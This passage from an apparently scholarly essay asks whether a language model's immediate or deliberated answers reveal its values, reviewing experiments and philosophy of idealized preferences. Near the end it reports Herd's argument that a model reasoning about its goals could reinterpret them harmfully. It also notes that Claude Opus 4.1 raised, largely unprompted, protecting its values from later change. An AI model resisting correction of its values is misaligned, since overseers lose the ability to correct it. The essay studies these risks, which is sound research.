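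When the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas both forced a choice, the correlation varied greatly from model to model. The researchers then allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends" in the abstract comparisons and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation rose for many models (from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B), presumably because the remaining comparisons reflected definite preferences. When the researchers also allowed these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. So many answers were neutral that the few decisive ones gave a poor ranking.

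The models had not changed between these measurements, but a researcher could have called the same model consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers the prompt allowed. Neutral answers made up 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons, depending on the model, so forcing a choice had hidden a great deal of indifference or uncertainty.

This experiment compared stated values with choices, not immediate answers with deliberated ones, but a researcher could apply the same check to the letter by offering "equal preference" and "depends" as options in both modes. If the model then gives one of these answers both times, the forced choice largely caused the earlier flip. If it still picks A immediately and B after reasoning, the forced choice can't explain the flip.

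A model may give a neutral answer because it has learned to say "it depends" about anything sensitive, not because it is indifferent. The researcher could check by slightly improving one option, for example by adding that delivering the letter would also return a family photograph to the son. If the model ranks the two options equally, this should make it choose delivery. If it still answers "depends" however good one option becomes, the answer is probably a habit.

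### When more thought makes the choice worse

People sometimes choose worse after analysing their reasons. Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with trained tasters than students who did not. One explanation is that people can easily put only some of their reasons into words, and they then adjust their ratings to fit those reasons. But trained tasters are a doubtful standard for someone else's preferences, since a student who disagrees with them may simply like a different jam.

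Qwen3-4B's choices about money show a similar pattern with less room for that objection. Without a chain of thought or an assigned role, the model had a switching point on 26 of 27 questions, meaning that it would wait for the delayed sum if it was large enough. With a chain of thought, it had one on only 10. It repeatedly wrote that money today "provides immediate access", and for that reason took \$31 at once over a guaranteed \$620 in a week. The reason is easy to state and sounds sensible, but it hardly justifies giving up 20 times as much money. Reasoning doesn't always have this effect, since the larger Qwen3-8B went from 8 switching points to 12.

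Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, gives a theory of when further reasoning should do harm. Suppose an agent doesn't know how reliable its evidence is. With each new consideration, it learns something about the question but also becomes more committed to a view of how far to trust its evidence. Bogdan penalizes this commitment and proves that, if the agent's uncertainty about reliability is broad enough, the best policy is to stop after a limited number of good considerations. Under stronger conditions, this policy is the same as *take-the-best*, a rule studied by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in which a person decides by the most reliable clue that favours one option and ignores the rest.

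Bogdan illustrates the idea with a hospital that has one ventilator and two patients with the same clinical outlook, a 35-year-old single parent and a 65-year-old senior physician. In his account, a model that reasons in three steps identifies the main ethical considerations and commits to a position, while one that reasons in fifteen may switch back and forth between ways of framing the problem and reach a less coherent position. He argues for this effect on moral questions but did not measure it, because his main experiment left out open-ended dilemmas, which would have needed human graders.

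That experiment tested seven models on 45 questions, using five prompts. The prompts ranged from one that demanded a direct answer to one that asked for about 15 steps of reasoning and one that set no limit. For 31 of the questions, such as forecasts of one-off events, the correct response was "cannot be determined". The other 14 had definite answers. When asked for a direct answer, the models declined to answer the unanswerable questions about three quarters of the time. Reasoning lowered this rate by an estimated 17.3 percentage points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5), but caused no such drop in accuracy on the questions with definite answers. The rate fell by nearly 40 points in Qwen2.5-14B, while in the two weakest models it stayed the same or rose slightly.

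The result shows that reasoning can turn a justified "cannot be determined" into an unjustified choice. It is weaker evidence that long reasoning is worse than short reasoning, because the main comparison put every prompt that asked for reasoning into one group. In a small pilot, Mistral-7B answered one question with "cannot be determined" every time when asked directly and never when asked to reason, even in three steps or fewer. The request to reason may itself have implied that there was an answer to find.

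A researcher could use the earlier test to distinguish overthinking from the correction of a shortcut. In that test, two actions affect the son's recovery through a series of causal links, and the model prefers that he recover whether it answers immediately or after deliberation. If deliberation corrects a rough guess, the model's choices should improve with more reasoning and then level off. If the model is overthinking, its choices should improve for a while and then get worse, or get worse from the start.

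### How the predictions compare

More than one of these mechanisms may affect the same answer. For example, a model might assign the answer letters nearly equal probabilities, then choose the one supported by the first argument in its chain of thought. The table shows the pattern each mechanism would produce if it were the main cause.

| Account | As reasoning lengthens | As wording changes | After distillation |
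|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut's error | Answers settle | Unfamiliar wording affects immediate answers most | Gap shrinks, including on similar new questions |
| Reasoning doesn't decide the answer | Answers don't follow the argument | Answers follow the question's wording more than the chain | Training on the chains' conclusions doesn't reproduce the deliberated answers |
| Pseudo-deliberation | More values appear in the chain, but the reply is no closer to them | Replies can change while the values in the chain stay the same | Direct replies show the same mismatch |
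| Separate habits | Answers shift once reasoning starts, then change little | Wording typical of one mode's training brings out its habit | One habit replaces the other where training reaches |
| Forced choice | Answers have no consistent direction | Gap mostly disappears when neutral answers are allowed | Model learns arbitrary picks that don't carry over to new questions |
| Overthinking | Choices eventually get worse | Prompts that ask for more reasons do more harm | Direct answers get worse |

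## Which answer reflects the system's values

Even if researchers knew which mechanism made a model's two answers differ, they would still have to decide whether either answer shows what the model values. A model that always picks A over B has a preference in the thin sense of a stable tendency to choose, but it might be repeating an error rather than expressing a value. A value should explain many of the model's choices and give the model a standard by which some of them are mistakes.

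The model's values might show in its deliberated answers, in its immediate answers, in neither, or in both, with a separate set of values for each mode.

### The case for the deliberated answer

The shortcut proposal suggests this argument:

1. Training shaped the model's immediate answers to approximate the results of a slower evaluation.
2. Where an approximation differs from its target, the approximation is wrong.
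3. The model carries out that slower evaluation when it writes a chain of thought.

If all three premises are true, the deliberated answer shows the model's values wherever the two answers differ.

Premise 1 fails for many models because neither pretraining nor ordinary reward training teaches a model to give immediate answers that match its own reasoning. Some developers do distil a model's reasoned answers into direct ones, so the premise can hold for those models on the kinds of question their training covered. But nobody can assume it holds for a model without knowing how that model was trained.

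Premise 2 can be questioned, even though it sounds true by definition. Someone could accept that the immediate answer is a poor approximation of the slower one and still ask why the slower one should count as the model's values. Moral philosophers have long asked a similar question about people. Many identify a person's good with what she would want under better conditions, an approach known as *idealization*. Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew, he would want himself to drink clear fluids, and on Railton's account this informed wish determines what is good for him. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith similarly argues that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, and he expects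 fully rational people to agree.

David Enoch objects that defenders of these theories struggle to explain why they idealize. He points out in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that philosophers who make value depend on our responses rarely count all our actual responses, and instead give some of them a special status. In an earlier paper he compared this with looking after a watch. We keep the battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, if a person's wishes determine what is good for her, it is unclear why her uninformed wishes should count for less.

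For a language model, the shortcut proposal offers a reply to Enoch's question. If training made the immediate answer track a slower evaluation, then that answer, like the watch, can be wrong about something other than itself. But this reply depends on premise 1. If training never aimed the immediate answer at the model's own reasoning, Enoch's question still needs an answer.

Premise 3 treats a chain of thought as roughly the better conditions these philosophers have in mind. A critic can object that Lonnie changes his mind because he learns something, whereas a model that reasons without looking anything up has only its weights and the prompt. The defender can reply that reasoning makes better use of what the model already has, such as by connecting the dying man's letter with his son's pain. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that idealization can play very different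 roles, which both its critics and its defenders have missed. The reply relies on a modest role, in which the model works out what follows from preferences it already has. A far more ambitious role would be to determine what the model would prefer if it knew everything.

The ambitious kind has well-known problems. In a 1994 passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, David Sobel argued that full information would remove limits that help shape how we value things. Someone who has always lived in a small religious community may value it partly because she has never known anything else. An adviser who knew every alternative firsthand could not value it in the same way. Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) starts from choices like that between a secular and a religious life, where each option would make us a different person, with different loves and hates.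 According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A fully informed self might have changed so much that its wishes would carry no authority for the original person.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motivations include her ideals about what kind of person to be. If so, an informed self that respected those ideals could keep its authority. The equivalent for a model would be a principle it accepts both when it answers immediately and when it deliberates. For example, it might accept in both cases that a promise made in ignorance doesn't bind. Reasoning that applies this principle has a better claim to express the model's values than reasoning that replaces it.

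Reflection can also end in different places depending on where it starts and when it stops. A model might choose A after 100 tokens of reasoning, B after 1,000 and A again after 10,000. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls this problem *indeterminacy*. He also describes *circularity*, since choosing the best way to reflect already requires a value judgement, and *passivity*, since someone who waits to be told what her ideal self would choose may be avoiding a decision that only she can make. He concludes that idealized values are poorly suited to be an authoritative standard, especially without strong empirical assumptions.

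It would be easier to tell which answer reflects the system's values if different ways of reflecting led to the same conclusion. Researchers can test whether they do by running the same model weights thousands of times from the same starting point. A person can think about a choice for the first time only once, so nobody can run this test properly on people.

### The case for the immediate answer

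The opposing argument is shorter:

1. An agent's values are the dispositions that govern what it does.
2. Immediate responses govern much of what a model does.

Nomy Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) supports premise 1 with an example from Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*. Huck has helped Jim, an enslaved man, to escape. He was raised to believe that this is theft from Jim's owner, and after thinking it over, he decides to turn Jim in. When two men hunting for runaways stop him on the river, he can't do it. He lies to protect Jim and then blames himself for being weak. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because his time with Jim has taught him to see Jim as a person, and he acts on what he sees, although he would never offer it as a reason. His deliberation goes wrong because it starts from what a slave-owning society taught him.

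On Arpaly's reading, Huck's lie expresses what he cares about because it responds to something that matters morally, and his friendship with Jim explains it. The lie would tell us much less about him if he had simply blurted out the first thing that came to mind. Arpaly therefore doesn't need a general rule that quick responses are more authentic. One could fairly object to such a rule that we side with Huck's quick response only because we know that slavery is wrong. If he had believed in abolition and handed Jim over in a moment of panic, we would side with his considered view.

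Habits raise a different problem for premise 1, because they can govern behaviour without reflecting what an agent currently wants, as in the heavily trained mice. A defender can narrow the premise to dispositions that respond to changes in the outcome. A model's immediate answer about the letter depends on the outcome if it changes when the letter becomes kind, but a model that still picks "deliver" however cruel the letter gets may only be reacting to the word "promise".

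Two studies from 2026 bear on premise 2 because they tested whether the preferences models express predict what they do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) kept reasoning to a minimum because they wanted automatic responses. They asked five leading models which of two possible donation recipients they preferred, covering every pair among 72 recipients. In separate conversations, they then asked the models for donation advice or gave them tasks that would earn money for one of the recipients.

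| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two recipients to give to | Rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advice on dividing \$100,000 | Rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give advice | More refusals for less preferred recipients in all five models |
| Accuracy on reading questions | Higher for preferred recipients in two models, lower in one, no clear relation in two |
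| Success on longer tasks with tools | No significant relation in any model |

The strong results in the top two rows are limited evidence because asking which charity a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers, and the models answered both questions with little or no reasoning. Preferences were only weakly related to behaviour that was less like the original question. In the model with the clearest effect on reading accuracy, accuracy was 88.9% for the least preferred recipients and 89.5% for the most preferred. The tests on longer tasks used only ten recipients per model, so they could have missed a small effect.

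Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a harder test. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a certain country, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. On average, the functions predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know the outcome compared the model's work for an outcome it ranked high with its work for one it ranked low.

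The judges picked the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), about what chance would produce. The models could do better, since work done under a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons. What the sponsor would fund also affected their work, which won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated outcome when the sponsor would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences of this kind don't act as incentives.

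Their result is evidence against the view that one-letter choices reveal what drives a model, but it doesn't favour the deliberated answer either. Even when the models could reason first, their essays were no better for preferred outcomes. Slama and colleagues offer a less damaging explanation for their own weak effects. Developers train models so heavily to be helpful that a preference about pandas may have little effect on the quality of an essay.

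Neither study measured a preference in both modes to see which version better predicted later behaviour. A researcher could do this with the letter by recording a model's immediate and deliberated answers, then having it work as a nurse's assistant with reasoning off in some runs and on in others. If the immediate answers predicted its conduct even when it reasoned, that would strongly support premise 2.

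Premise 2 also becomes less secure as newer models reason before nearly everything they do. Single forward passes still matter, because each token in a chain of reasoning comes from one. But the passes that write a paragraph about the son's feelings need not have the same tendencies as the pass that picks a letter.

### The case that neither answer does

Both earlier positions assume that the model already had a preference, which one of its answers reveals. Paul Slovic's work with Sarah Lichtenstein on choices and prices made that assumption look doubtful for people. In "The Construction of Preference" (1995), Slovic argued that people often build a preference when someone asks for it. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the idea with a baseball umpire who thinks pitches are nothing until he calls them, in contrast to one who calls them as he sees them and another who calls them as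 they are.

Applied to a language model, the argument has two premises:

1. The model has no settled preference between the options before it receives the question.
2. The form of the question determines how the model puts an answer together.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, provide some evidence for premise 2. They had models decide from written records whether a patient had a disease, with the option to defer the decision. In a separate conversation, they also asked the model how likely the disease was. From the decisions and probabilities, they estimated how heavily the model weighed each kind of mistake.

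A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a model puts the probability of disease at 0.2, and treats a missed case as five times as costly as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1, the expected costs are

$$\text{diagnose: } 0.8 \times 1 = 0.8, \qquad \text{rule out: } 0.2 \times 5 = 1, \qquad \text{defer: } d$$

A model acts as if $d$ is below 0.8 when it defers and above 0.8 when it makes a diagnosis.

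When the researchers added the model's own probability to the prompt, the implied costs changed substantially. The models deferred less often, as if deferring had become more costly, although nothing about the patients had changed. Corrected beliefs alone can't explain this, because when the researchers supplied accurate probabilities, they could predict the resulting benefit well only by assuming that the implied costs had changed too.

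One objection to the construction view is that some preferences hardly depend on the form of the question. The models in Slama and colleagues' study also ranked 36 recipients all at once, and these rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with the rankings from pairwise choices. A defender of construction can reply that a model might build the same ranking each time from the same associations, and Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect associations from training. But a defender who says this gives up most of what made the position interesting, because if a model reliably constructs the same preference in every format, we can predict and explain its choices just as well as if it had stored the preference.

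Premise 1 therefore needs evidence that the model's answers depend more on the question's format than on its content, and that they never settle. For the letter, a researcher could ask the model to choose an action, rate both actions from 1 to 7 and advise the nurse, then repeat the questions with a much more hurtful letter. If the format changes the answer more than the added hurt does, and longer reasoning brings the answers no closer together, the model probably has no standing preference about this letter, though it could still have one about pandas.

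### The case that each answer does, for its own mode

The last position avoids choosing between the answers:

1. In each mode, the model's choices are stable enough to predict its other choices in that mode.
2. No further standard makes one mode the model's real one.

On this view, values belong to a set of weights together with a way of running them. Each mode $m$ has its own utility function $u_m$, so the weights alone don't determine a single utility function $u$ for the model.

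In Yamin and colleagues' study, GPT-5 described its own decisions much better when it reasoned more. At the minimal reasoning setting, the costs it reported when asked accounted for only 24.2% of its decisions, while the costs that the researchers estimated from those decisions accounted for 82.2%. At the high setting, the figures were 58.0% and 74.6%. The comparison favors the estimated costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. Even so, 24.2% is very poor, since random guesses among the three possible decisions would match about a third of the time.

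Under Premise 1, each combination of language, temperature and assigned character might need its own utility function, because all three affect a model's choices. A theory with that many functions can fit anything. A sensible reply is to add a new set of values only if it improves predictions of the model's choices. A researcher could fit one utility function to half of the choices from both modes, fit a separate function for each mode to the same half, and compare how well the two approaches predict the other half. If the single function does about as well, there is no reason to divide the model's values by mode.

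Premise 2 is false when the immediate and deliberated modes share a standard, as GPT-5.4 Nano's did on the ladders of better and worse outcomes. If an immediate choice contradicts that standard, it makes more sense to call it a mistake than to treat it as evidence of separate values. The defender can accept this and still hold the position for disagreements where the modes share no standard.

I think this position works well for predicting a model's behavior but doesn't address which answer is mistaken. A company that wants to know how a model will behave in a voice application with reasoning off can look at the values for that mode. The position doesn't help a developer who wants to know which answer to correct. She could train the two modes to agree, but the position gives her no reason to change one rather than the other. It also offers little help when a single task uses both modes, as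 when a model decides for itself whether to reason.

### Three test cases

The positions are easier to compare in cases where we know how the model arrived at each answer. In the first case, a model wants patients to recover, but it learned in training to recommend a medicine that has since turned out to be dangerous. Given a prompt that mentions the danger, the model immediately recommends the medicine but rejects it after reasoning, much as the woman with the outdated value for the café changes her mind when she thinks about the noise.

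In the second case, half of a model's chains of thought about the letter start with the promise and half start with the son. Those that start with the promise end in delivering the letter 95% of the time, and those that start with the son end in destroying it 95% of the time.

In the third case, a developer rewards a model for single-character answers that keep promises, but never trains its reasoning about promises. The model chooses to deliver the letter when it answers immediately, but to destroy it when it reasons first.

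| Position | Dangerous medicine | Chains that end opposed | Only quick answers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberated answer | Right | Gives no single answer | Wrong to treat the quick answer as a failed copy |
| Immediate answer | Mistakes an outdated estimate for an aim | Gives one answer, perhaps an arbitrary one | Right about what the training instilled |
| Neither | Misses the aim of helping patients | Fits best | Misses a stable trained tendency |
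| Each for its own mode | Counts one aim as two | Needs a separate mode for each opening | Fits best |

The deliberated answer wins in the medicine case only because the prompt mentions the danger, which reasoning alone could not have revealed.

With the opposed chains, the model delivers the letter in half of all runs, since 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. A researcher who looked only at the total would think the model was indifferent, although nearly every chain ends in a firm choice. A defender of deliberation could give the model one chain of each kind and ask it to decide between them. If it reliably made the same decision in either order, that decision could fairly be called its considered view. If the decision changed with the order, more reflection would only have made the answer depend on the order of the chains instead of on which chain the model happened to produce.

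The medicine case and the case of the trained quick answers can look identical from outside, but the immediate answer is a mistake by the model's own standard only in the medicine case. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would need to know how developers trained the model, or find an aim that it pursues in both its immediate and deliberated answers.

### When a model reasons about its own goals

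Seth Herd's 2025 essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* considers what could happen if a model reasoned about its own goals instead of a dilemma. Herd imagines SuperClaude, a future assistant that behaves well and can work on long tasks. Each time it finishes a step, it checks what the step was for. Usually it traces the step back to the user's request and stops there, but one day it might ask why it follows users' requests at all.

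Herd gives several reasons to expect this. Developers train models to clarify unclear goals, because an agent that misunderstands its task tends to fail at it, and a user's goals aren't sharply separate from the model's own. The model's own goals are also unclear, since they exist only as patterns in its weights. To clarify them, it might consider how its values would apply in situations far from anything in training, such as running the world. Values that worked well in ordinary conversations could then lead it to conclusions nobody intended, such as that preventing harm means forcing people to be safe. With even a little long-term memory, it could keep acting on such a conclusion.

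Herd likens a language model's shift from immediate to deliberated answers to the switch from habitual to planned choice. In Daw and colleagues' account, that switch leaves an animal's goals unchanged, but Herd doubts that a model's goals are as secure. People have brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working while they reason, whereas he thinks a language model's values are closer to habits.

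One commenter replied that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it. People who question whether they want to feel thirst still feel it. A language model likewise can't reason its way out of predicting tokens, and developers have used a great deal of computation to train it to follow instructions. This is a good reason to doubt that a few paragraphs of reflection would undo the training. But reasoning does override some trained habits, as it sometimes did with refusals in Yan and colleagues' experiments, although those models weren't reasoning about their goals.

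Herd's essay also answers two objections. One is that an agent seems to have no reason to question a goal if the only result would be to abandon it, because an agent sent to fetch coffee won't fetch it if it decides to do something else. Herd replies that an agent has reason to understand its goals better, and that a new interpretation can change its behaviour as much as a new goal. The other objection is that training on long tasks should discourage a model from drifting away from its assignment. Herd points out that training has nothing left to penalize once the model stops drifting, so the habit of staying on task may be only just strong enough for the situations that training included.

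There is little direct evidence for the argument. As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiment that tested it. He tried one long conversation with Claude Opus 4.1, which could follow the reasoning but needed a lot of prompting to explore it in depth. The model also raised, more or less unprompted, the idea of protecting its values from later change. One conversation can't show how often the model would do either.

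### What tests of immediate answers can show

A test that allows only a one-letter answer can help predict what a model does without reasoning, including the advice it gives. It becomes misleading when someone uses it to judge what the model will do in other settings.

Treating a model's answers as its values can cause false alarms. Earlier work on utilities found that models valued people of some nationalities above others, which sounds dangerous in a system that might act on that ranking. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that such a ranking needn't affect how hard a model works, though it could still do harm by affecting the advice the model gives.

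A test of immediate answers can also give false reassurance, and Herd's argument matters here even if the danger is rare. Suppose that one long chain of thought in 1,000 ends with the model reinterpreting its goals in a harmful way. A test of immediate answers would never find this, however many questions it included, because the model would not be able to write such a chain. A test with 100 long chains would have about a 10% chance of catching one, and a researcher would need about 3,000 chains for a 95% chance. An agent that runs 10,000 long tasks would produce about ten on average, and Herd thinks that one might be enough if the agent can remember its conclusions.

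Researchers should therefore at least test a model in the mode in which people will use it. For an agent that works on long tasks, they should also vary how its reasoning begins and how long it lasts, and include some chains where the model questions its own goals. They could then ask for a one-letter answer while the chain is still in the model's input, and again in a new conversation with access only to the model's saved memory. If the changed answer also appears in the new conversation, the reasoning has affected more than the reply that followed it.
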